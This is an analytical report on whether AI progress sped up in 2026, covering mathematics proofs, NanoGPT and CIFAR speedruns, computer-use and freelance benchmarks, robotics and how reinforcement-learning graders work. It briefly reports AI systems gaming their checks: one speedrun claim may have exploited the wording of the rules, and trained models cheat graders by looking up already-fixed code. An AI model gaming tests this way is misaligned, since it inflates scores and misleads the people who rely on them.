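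Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were among the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In August, METR called that list too sparse to reveal a trend, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, in 2002–2003. At one solution every 26 years, the chance of two in any three months is about 1 in 20,000. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. METR's cautious assessment of mathematics is therefore out of date, and the acceleration is now hard to doubt.

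AI's contribution to the speed-up is a little less certain. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting that might let him combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end of the argument. The article also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. If that draft is correct, mathematicians would have settled the question at about the same time without AI.

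Solving a problem can also contribute less to mathematics than it appears to. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and several independent checkers confirmed it within a day. But there is no version that people can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new ideas, and they do not yet know whether this proof contains any.

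None of these results makes AI cheaper to train. VP ≠ VNP, for example, rules out a fast method. Williams thinks that proving the Riemann hypothesis may take skills similar to those needed to optimise AI models, so AI progress could speed up. But skill at such proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

### Algorithms and training speed

METR bases its verdict on algorithms on seven series. Only two of them are about training neural networks: the NanoGPT speedrun and the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a race to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. Two others measure progress on a class of optimisation problems common in logistics. The remaining three cover the compression of a fixed Wikipedia file, the chess program Stockfish, and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

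Several of these series could hardly have shown a break in January 2026. One of the optimisation series gets one data point a year and did not yet have one for 2026. The compression record has stood since October 2023, and the matrix limit last improved in 2024. Stockfish is more informative, because testers run each new version against a fixed opponent for 20,000 games. It has improved by around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration.

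In the CIFAR-10 contest, an AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. As of August, the contest had not acknowledged a later claim of 1.828 seconds, made with Claude Fable. METR notes that the program behind that claim may have exploited the wording of the rules. Neither gain was unusually large for this contest.

The NanoGPT record has changed the most since METR's August note. The table combines METR's counts, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the list of records that Brunborg (2026) published alongside his own record in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

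| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Average cut per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes | 29% |
| January to July 2025 | 3 minutes | About 3 minutes | Almost none |
| July to October 2025 | About 175 seconds | 140 seconds | 7% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 140 seconds | 86 seconds | 9% |
| March to October 2026 | 86 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 30% |

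For comparison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated in January 2026 that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen about 2.5-fold a year since 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about 7% a month, so the contest's progress between July 2025 and March 2026 was close to normal. METR thought unacknowledged use of AI might have contributed to that progress.

Two records account for most of the apparent acceleration in the last row. Before them, the best time was 67.6 seconds. One submission then cut it to 39.9 seconds by combining many changes, including less precise arithmetic, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model during training) and a large table of word sequences. On 28 October, Herman Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds.

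Brunborg used the computer's mostly idle ordinary processors to build a table of which words tend to follow each sequence of words in the training data. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with text that appears only a few times in the training data, which language models learn poorly. His reported losses imply that for some rare passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, hints raised the typical probability of the correct next token from 1–3% to 83–97%. However, most of the overall gain came from ordinary short phrases.

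The NanoGPT series therefore no longer supports the claim that nothing has changed, but it does not yet show a lasting acceleration. One very good idea can produce a large drop without making the next idea come sooner. The contest also moved this fast in 2024, when contestants were mostly importing techniques from published research. A model trained for months sees common phrases often enough to learn them, so hints would probably save it much less. METR had warned in April that tricks that work on small models can fail on large ones, although developers of leading Chinese models have adopted Muon, an optimizer invented in the contest.

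### What AI has contributed to the speed records

METR's April review of the contest covered 77 records by 36 contributors, who made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work another threefold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. METR judged that the four records credited to AI all used imported or adapted techniques and that none involved a deep idea. But a random selection of recent human records looked much the same. One of the AI systems found that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months.

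By August there were five AI-credited records. The first four also credit a person, and nobody published how much computing they took or how many failed attempts came first. In June, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from the AI company Recursive, reported that the company's automated system had set new records in small-model training speed and in the design of low-level programs for chips.

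Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power for AI, has run more controlled tests on a separate NanoGPT track, where contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 runs in two weeks in the spring. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930.

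By August people had regained the lead with 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect then gave 18 models a baseline of 3,290 steps to improve on, in 153 attempts that lasted up to about eight days. According to its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 82% of the gap to the human record. The second-best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54%. Fable 5 had closed only 41% after the first day, so it kept finding improvements for much longer than the agents in METR's earlier comparisons, which soon ran out of ideas.

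These results suggest that AI can improve such records when someone pays for thousands of experiments, but that people, who may have used AI themselves, improved this one more. They do not suggest that AI cannot do the work. Agents had hardly appeared in these contests before 2026.

### Could faster progress be hidden?

AI companies have strong reasons to keep better training methods secret. In the video for Anthropic's stock-market launch in November 2026, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", the company's term for discoveries that raise algorithmic efficiency. According to a transcript by Willison, Brown calls them a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate. Anthropic would lose most of that advantage if it published them. Brown also says that Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months.

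Secrecy is probably the best reason to distrust the public record, and it fits METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. But companies also kept training methods secret before 2026, and a constant level of secrecy would hide some of the progress without hiding a change in its pace. Secrecy could have flattened the public trend only if it increased, or if the people and computing behind the best ideas moved into companies. It also does not explain why progress on Stockfish did not speed up, since AI companies have little reason to hide a better chess program. And Brown, who had every reason to impress the investors he was addressing, described Claude finding multipliers entirely by itself as something still to come.

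Companies have disclosed useful but modest gains. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. OpenAI said work by GPT-5.6 Sol made its models generate text over 15% more efficiently.

Differences in spending may matter as much as secrecy. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, while METR estimated the value of all human work on the NanoGPT contest at about $250,000. On this view, security discoveries sped up because people paid for an enormous search, and training records could speed up too if somebody paid for a similar one. But METR points to a January 2026 study in which a simple model improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems it tried,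 at trivial cost. If progress is that cheap, it is puzzling that so little has appeared in the long-running series.

METR also suggests that discoveries may seem to accelerate most where the data are best. That explains little of the difference between these series. Speedrun times are recorded to a fraction of a second on fixed hardware, but only the vulnerability and mathematics series rose, and vulnerability counts and solution dates are much less reliable.

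Some public models are also restricted in how much they help with AI development. Anthropic limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models, such as designing training pipelines or AI chips, and at first did so without telling users. Outsiders may therefore get less help with AI research than Anthropic's own staff do. But the restriction cannot have been decisive in the speedruns, because Fable 5 did better than all the other models in Prime Intellect's test.

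METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists both vulnerability discovery and optimisation among the tasks where AI agents do well because progress is easy to verify, but the two fields also count different things. A security researcher can point AI at thousands of programs that few people have examined closely, and every flaw adds to the total, whereas a new training speed record must beat everything that dozens of contestants have already tried on one program. An AI equally good at both tasks could therefore multiply the number of known vulnerabilities within months but barely improve a speed record.

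## Whether computer use, professional work and physical tasks are catching up

Many people who expect AI's research abilities to speed up first also expect the gains to spread to other work later. Progress in domains such as office work and household robotics is a test of whether the gains spread.

A domain that is behind coding might have started later but be improving just as fast, might speed up some time after coding did, or might stay slow and fall further behind. In the first case the lag stays constant, which suggests that the same cause is improving both domains. Only the later speed-up looks like gains spreading from research, and even that is weak evidence unless something links it to the progress in coding.

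### Computer use

The best-known test of computer use, OSWorld, uses small jobs on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students complete about 72% of them, typically taking two minutes per job. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best AI score rose from roughly 12% in the benchmark's early days to 66.3% with Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% in August 2026.

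AI has thus overtaken the students, but OSWorld scores are a poor measure of how fast that happened. Epoch AI found that the benchmark's maintainers revised most of the instructions in July 2025 and another tenth afterwards. If the old wording had made some tasks impossible, fixing it would have raised scores without any improvement in AI. About a tenth of the tasks still had serious errors when Epoch AI reviewed them.

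XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these short tasks with 108 longer ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim by matching receipts to bank charges, finding personal details in an old report and reacting to an email that arrives midway. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks. It scored 54.8% with partial credit, so it often did much of a task without finishing it. Steel.dev, which compiles reported scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for complete tasks, though Anthropic ran that test with modified tasks and grading.

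METR's method can convert these scores into rough time horizons, using its usual slope of 0.6 and the time a human typically needs for a task in each set. The table compares these horizons with the longest software horizons from about the same date.

| Period | Computer-use score | Computer-use horizon | Software horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Just over 40% on OSWorld | 1.6 minutes | About 100 minutes | About 60 |
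| June 2026 | 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | 20 minutes | At least 16 hours | At least 48 |
| Autumn 2026 | 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 (modified) | 65 minutes | About 40 hours | About 37 |

On these figures, the horizons for computer use and software have both doubled every three to four months since spring 2025, so computer use has kept pace but has not clearly caught up. The ratio between them is still close to the 40- to 100-fold gap METR found that year. The computer-use horizon is about an hour, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had on software tasks in February 2025, more than a year and a half earlier.

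The estimates are rough, but two sets of tasks give similar horizons for Opus 4.8. Its 83.5% score on the original OSWorld implies 17 minutes, close to the 20 minutes from the much longer tasks. The fall in the ratio is less reliable, because the June test did not include Claude Mythos Preview, the model used for the software figure, and the autumn test used modified tasks.

Progress in computer use also seems to have sped up. A score of 12% in April 2024, when OSWorld came out, corresponds to a time horizon of about 15 seconds, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months over the following year. Progress in software sped up over the same period, and because OSWorld was revised in July 2025, it is impossible to tell which sped up first.

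In a May 2025 comment on *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa predicted this pattern. He expected other domains to be harder by a constant factor but to improve at similar rates. The person he was replying to expected benchmarks closer to real economic output to improve more slowly.

### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests that second prediction. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and software development, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

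Scores on the index have risen very fast for a test so close to paid work. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) recounts that Anthropic published a figure of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

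It is harder to tell whether the pace changed. The next table converts the scores into numbers of projects.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | By October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The pace of progress before February is almost unknown, because the gain was only four projects, which could easily be chance. Progress looks faster after February, but the Center for AI Safety changed the test conditions between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, giving agents up to 24 hours per project and adding a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the default. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under the new conditions, so Fable 5's lead over it probably reflects a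 better model as well as a larger budget.

These results cannot be converted into a time horizon, because AI does no worse on projects that took people longer. It can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The index also includes software projects, so its overall success rate does not show how much of the rise came from other fields.

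By contrast, newer models have shown little or no improvement on two tests in law and finance. In Stanford HAI's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 68.7% on MortgageTax, a test of extracting and calculating figures from images of tax documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.5% a year later. Between those two models, METR's estimate of the software horizon rose from 59 minutes to about 12 hours. On CaseLaw, a set of questions about court decisions, GPT-4.1 from April 2025 scored 69.9%, higher than the newer GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1 had the best score, 73.4%.

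AI barely improved on some professional tasks while its coding ability improved greatly. The tests may be part of the reason. The best models' scores on MortgageTax are within four points of each other, which could mean that some answer keys are wrong or some images are unreadable. On CaseLaw, models often relied on general knowledge when they should have used the supplied documents, and better reasoning might not fix this.

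Scores have risen more on longer professional tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* tests models on investment banking, corporate law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. Claude Opus 5 scores 65.8% and the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%, each with a margin of error of about 5 points. The overall score does not show how much of that gain came from law.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined this benchmark along with the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

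Epoch AI has tested AI on tasks with more context, drawn from its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed at every part of his job that he tried to hand over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were meeting about 65% of the grading criteria on a wider set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two trials used different tasks and grading, so they do not establish a trend.

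### Visual perception

Vision is the clearest case of a domain speeding up after coding did. Epoch AI collected scores on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), which tests whether models understand pictures of simple physical situations, and on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming problems. The table shows some of the models tested on both.

| Model | Released | Programming | Visual physics |
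|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 18% | 40% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 62% | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 80% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 52% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 72% | 38% |

Gains in programming did not automatically bring gains in visual physics. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, was far better than GPT-4o at programming but no better at visual physics. Visual physics scores rose only with OpenAI's next generation, four months later, and GPT-5 reached 66% in August 2025. Over seven months, Anthropic's models gained 20 points in programming but only 5 in visual physics.

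This order fits a new training method that was applied to text before images. Coding agents probably came too late to be the cause, as with the acceleration of 2024. The data end in September 2025, so they cannot show whether Claude caught up after that.

Reading analogue clocks is a well-known weakness of AI. Stanford HAI reports that the best model read 50.1% of clocks correctly on ClockBench, compared with 90.1% for people, even though AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. We can't tell from a single score whether AI is catching up.

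As of December 2026, agents still made visual errors in otherwise easy work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) gave agents only screenshots and tested them on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best three models scored 98%. Two tasks that required following a drawn line accounted for more than 80% of the points that the top four models lost.

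### Driving and household robots

Driving is harder to judge because companies publish more about the number of rides than about how well their cars drive. Waymo's paid trips in California rose from almost none in mid-2023 to about 284,000 a week in late 2025, according to Stanford HAI. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service provided 4 million rides in 2024, a third more than the year before, and about 11 million in 2025. Both services grew faster in 2025, but the number of rides also depends on how many cars a company owns and where regulators allow them.

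By Waymo's own count up to September 2025, its self-driving cars had been in 8 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, whereas human drivers would have had 198 over the same distance in the same areas. Driving AI is therefore highly capable in the places where it operates. The only growth rate available is METR's estimate for Tesla's system, a doubling about every 20 months, which is much slower than the rate for software. There is too little data to tell whether progress in driving has sped up.

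Household robots are far less capable. BEHAVIOR-1K simulates chores that people said they would like a robot to do. In its 2025 contest, the best team fully completed 12.4% of the tasks and achieved about 26% of the required goals. Stanford HAI's summary cites a 12% success rate on "real household tasks", but that figure comes from this simulation. Success in real homes could be lower, since a simulation leaves out much that can go wrong.

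RLBench, where simulated robots do simpler tasks such as picking up and stacking objects, has a longer record. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026. The odds of success doubled about once a year, compared with more than twice a year on OSWorld. This comparison is loose because benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with ability, but it fits the general impression that robotics is improving more slowly.

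Robotics is short of training data. Language models can learn from billions of pages of text, but every example of a robot at work requires a real robot or a detailed simulation, and both are slow and expensive. If this shortage limits progress, better training algorithms may help robots much less than they help coding.

One recent result suggests that general models may nevertheless be starting to improve robotics. Hinchcliffe reports that Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.2 control a pair of simulated robot arms on a test called RoboDojo. Claude scored 64.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. If later general models keep improving on such tests, gains in robotics might begin to follow gains in language models much more closely. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and two scores from one autumn are too few to show a trend.

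### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it, and AI may need the same ability to take over long-term work. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, launched in July 2026, has models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Bogaart and colleagues reported little evidence that models learned from earlier games.

AI models have made more progress in other games. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter on AI, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Fable finished the similar *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. OpenAI later announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and had used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels.

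These results do not necessarily conflict. Finishing *Pokémon* requires a model to make progress within one long game, whereas EBR-bench requires it to carry lessons from one game into the next. EBR-bench's July result may also be out of date, since Astra is a newer model. Either way, the benchmark is too recent to show a trend.

### Which domains are catching up

The next table gives the first and latest results for each domain and the pattern that fits best.

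| Domain and test | First result | Latest result | Human level | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, OSWorld | About 12%, 2024 | 86% for a general model, August 2026 | 72% | Constant lag behind coding |
| Freelance work, Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | A professional's work is the pass mark | Fast, but too short to date a change |
| Law, CaseLaw | 69.9%, model from April 2025 | 73.4%, early 2026 | None | Slow, though the test may be at fault |
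| Visual physics, VPCT | 34%, model from July 2024 | 66%, August 2025 | None | Sped up after coding |
| Clock reading, ClockBench | 50.1%, 2026 report | No later result | 90.1% | Too short to tell |
| Driving, Tesla disengagements | Doubling every 20 months, up to 2025 | No later estimate | None | Slow |
| Simple robot tasks, RLBench | About 48%, 2022 | 89.4%, January 2026 | None | Slow |
| Household tasks, BEHAVIOR-1K | 12.4%, 2025 | No later result | None | Too short to tell |
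| Learning from experience, EBR-bench | Little evidence of learning, July 2026 | No later result | None | Too short to tell |

Only visual physics clearly sped up after coding did, and it did so too early for AI-driven AI research to be a likely cause. Freelance work may have sped up too. Its fastest recorded gains came in 2026, when AI was doing a growing share of AI companies' research, but without a reliable record from 2024 and 2025, those gains could also be part of an older trend.

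Forecasts offer another way to compare domains, by showing where progress surprised people. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence set two milestones for the year in each of five fields, an easier one with an estimated 80% chance of being met and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By mid-August, mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. Several AI systems had earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions. Playing and designing games were slightly ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

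The logistics milestones were to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and a wedding for 100. The author found no documented case of AI organising such a party, and considered the wedding far out of reach because AI is not yet reliable enough and lacks judgement. But the same author's early 2026 forecast for software looked too low by March.

Software and mathematics thus beat expectations by more than ordinary organising did. But a forecast can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged the field, even if progress there was steady. The author also notes that AI reaches milestones more easily when they are easy to specify. One earlier forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In May 2025, Ho expected OSWorld scores above 85% by the end of that year, but general models took about six months longer.

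### Has coding skill carried over?

Computer use may have kept up with coding because models use their coding skill to do office tasks, because developers trained them specifically to operate software, or because their vision improved. Only the first would be a clear case of gains spreading from coding.

Coding helps with some computer tasks. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only typed commands, and that in another 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. Some models installed programming tools they hadn't been given. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. The Center for AI Safety runs the Remote Labor Index on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with an added tool for using the screen.

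But by late 2026 the best models hardly needed this help on short tasks. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with coding tools, the top models' scores rose by only two to three points, though the cost fell by half to two-thirds. Fable 5 also scored 86% on OSWorld without special tools for running code, although a model can still open a command window by clicking. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between code and clicking and completed 18.2% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

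The types of errors have also changed since the original OSWorld study, where misplaced clicks were the main problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks and found that poor planning and failure to check results had become more common causes of failure than errors in seeing and clicking. About 15% of the attempts should not have counted as failures. Artificial Analysis found five models that lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

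Clicking has not improved equally everywhere. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) graded more than 2,800 intermediate steps rather than only the final result, and still found clicking mistakes. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this stricter test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Even so, the shift away from misplaced clicks suggests that much of the early progress came from better vision or training in using screens, since writing better code does not help a model find a button.

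On long tasks, agents now fail mainly because they forget instructions, miss new information, guess when they should ask, and do not check their work. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Programming also requires keeping track of requirements and checking results, so training on code could plausibly improve these habits on other tasks too. But the transfer must be incomplete so far, because the best models have a 50% chance of completing programming tasks that take a person a week, while Fable 5.1 finished fewer than half of the desktop tasks that take a person under two hours.

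Training on one kind of computer use carries over only partly to similar kinds. Epoch AI cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained models on recordings of people using different operating systems. Adding data from a second system improved performance on the first, but a model trained on only one system did worse on the other system than a model trained directly on that system. Writing code and operating a desktop differ much more than two operating systems do, so developers probably had to train models for computer use separately.

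None of these comparisons between leading models can isolate the effect of coding practice, because each new model also has more training on screens and better vision. To separate the causes, a developer could train two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with coding practice and one without, and test both on the same desktop tasks. If the copy with coding practice did much better without writing any code, that would be direct evidence that gains in coding spread to other work.

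## Whether easy checking, targeted training or spending explains the order

Coding helps to build AI, and a computer can often check the result. Most office work has neither property, so comparing it with coding cannot show which property made coding improve faster. Sorting tasks by both properties helps to separate their effects.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Central to AI research | Optimising software, such as training code | Judging which research to pursue |
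| Less central | Contest mathematics, finding software vulnerabilities | Management, nursing |

Contest mathematics and research judgement are the most informative pair to compare, because mathematics is easy to check but isn't part of AI research, while research judgement is part of AI research but hard to check. Mathematics should speed up first if easy checking decides the order, and research judgement should if developers' focus on AI research decides it, provided they know how to train it. Software optimisation and nursing are the least informative pair, since nearly every explanation predicts that software optimisation will speed up first.

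Other pairs differ in only one property. Software optimisation and contest mathematics are both easy to check, so if software optimisation sped up more, that would suggest deliberate targeting or a narrow feedback loop. Software optimisation and research judgement both matter to AI research, so if software optimisation sped up more, that would suggest easy checking was the cause. A spending surge or a general feedback loop should also speed up management and nursing, so progress in those domains can help identify a general cause.

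So far the evidence favours easy checking as the explanation. Mathematics sped up along with software in 2024, cybersecurity has improved almost as fast as software on the best-matched estimates, and discoveries of vulnerabilities have risen far more than records for training speed. Easily checked tasks that help AI research have not clearly sped up more than other easily checked tasks. Research judgement lags except on TasteVal, where quick, clear feedback makes the tasks easier to check than most research.

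However, low scores for research judgement show that AI is bad at it, not that it is improving slowly. There is even less evidence on management and nursing, so a general speed-up could be happening there without appearing in the benchmarks.

### How training on checkable tasks raises scores

A training task has an instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores the result. The model attempts the task inside an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Training then makes the successful strategies more likely, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers around the start of 2026.

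Some common methods compare attempts at the same task with each other. In simplified form:

adjustment for an attempt = its score − the average score of all the attempts

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug 64 times and succeeds four times. The average score is 0.06, so training strongly reinforces the four successes (+0.94 each) and slightly discourages the 60 failures (−0.06 each). If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing.

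A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will succeed. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 6%. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2–3% of the time, and a developer might drop a task once the rate reaches about 70%. As the model improves, it starts to succeed at tasks that used to be impossible, so developers need tasks with a wide range of difficulty.

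Code and mathematics suit this process well. Models are trained on so much of both that they sometimes succeed from the start. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds and then restore the original code for the next attempt. Most mathematics problems need only a known answer, without an environment.

By contrast, nobody can treat one patient 64 times from the same starting point. Repeated attempts can be used to train research judgement, but they are expensive. If scoring a series of experiments takes 40 hours on one chip, as on TasteVal, 64 attempts take 2,560 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, one round of attempts at one task costs about $5,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 for all the computing a typical task uses during training.

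Graders also reward only what they can detect, and programs that pass the same tests may differ greatly in how well they are designed. Models find ways to cheat, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Scores on benchmarks with similar tests may therefore rise more than the quality of the work.

Developers can make some hard-to-check tasks easier to check. They can have another AI model grade the work against a list of criteria, or build a copy of Excel and compare the spreadsheet a model makes there with a correct one. If easy checking explains the order of gains, progress on office tasks should speed up after developers build graders for them.

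### How far the gains carry over

Training on code could still improve judgement if it taught general habits such as planning, but the early reasoning models showed little sign of this. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's o1 gained most in domains with checkable answers, and that reasoning models struggled to improve where the goal was vaguer. A later model, o3, could zoom in on a photograph and work out where it was taken, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do so. Its training did carry over to a new task in this case, but that task also had a definite answer.

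In November 2026, METR tested models on less clearly defined tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the best models' time horizon on METR's main tasks had reached about a working week.

These results do not measure how much the training on checkable tasks helped. The models' test designs might have been even worse a year earlier, and AI could improve a lot at design before METR's staff found any result useful.

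Gains may not carry over well even between easily checked subjects. One founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up when progress in coding with tools did, which also suggests that gains carry over poorly. If they do, each domain may speed up mainly when developers train for it. OpenAI trained o1 on both mathematics and code, which would explain why those two sped up together.

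Results are also uneven within AI research. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to the company's own measurements, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A computer can test much inference code automatically, so easy checking does not guarantee high ability.

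### What developers pay to train

Developers' spending on training environments gives some idea of which abilities they choose to train. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

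Computing costs much more than the tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. But the choice of tasks also determines how companies use some of that computing. If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion on tasks at the usual prices, it would get 500,000 to 5 million of them. Training on them, at $2,400 of computing per task, would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

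Interviewees described the mix of domains only in general terms. Code and mathematics came first and were still the most plentiful. Demand remained strong for coding but might be shrinking for mathematics. The main growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that AI companies concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". SemiAnalysis describes environments that imitate Slack, Salesforce and Gmail, which it says developers can combine with a code editor so that a Slack message changes the request halfway through a software task.

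Developers bought training tasks for different kinds of work in roughly the order that models improved at them. Progress sped up first in mathematics and code. The Remote Labor Index recorded its fastest gains in freelance work in 2026, after demand for office-work training environments had started to grow. So if progress seems to spread from coding to office work, that may be because developers have started training models for office work.

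These purchases do not suggest that companies target AI research above all. The growth in office work is more consistent with Erdil and Barnett's argument about profit. However, purchases probably understate how much companies train models for research, because AI companies build some environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities secret and partly because they are already experts in AI research.

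Suppliers offer some research tasks. Surge AI's catalogue, *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, includes tasks in which an agent might have to produce a faster training run. Prime Intellect has offered rewards for building environments based on the NanoGPT speedrun. A model that does well on a training-speed test may therefore have practised very similar tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI wants to automate all of research but has got furthest with well-defined tasks, which suggests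 that targeting works best where results are easy to check.

### Does the growth in computing fit?

If a spending surge caused the acceleration, chip sales should have surged first. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further recently, but this slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

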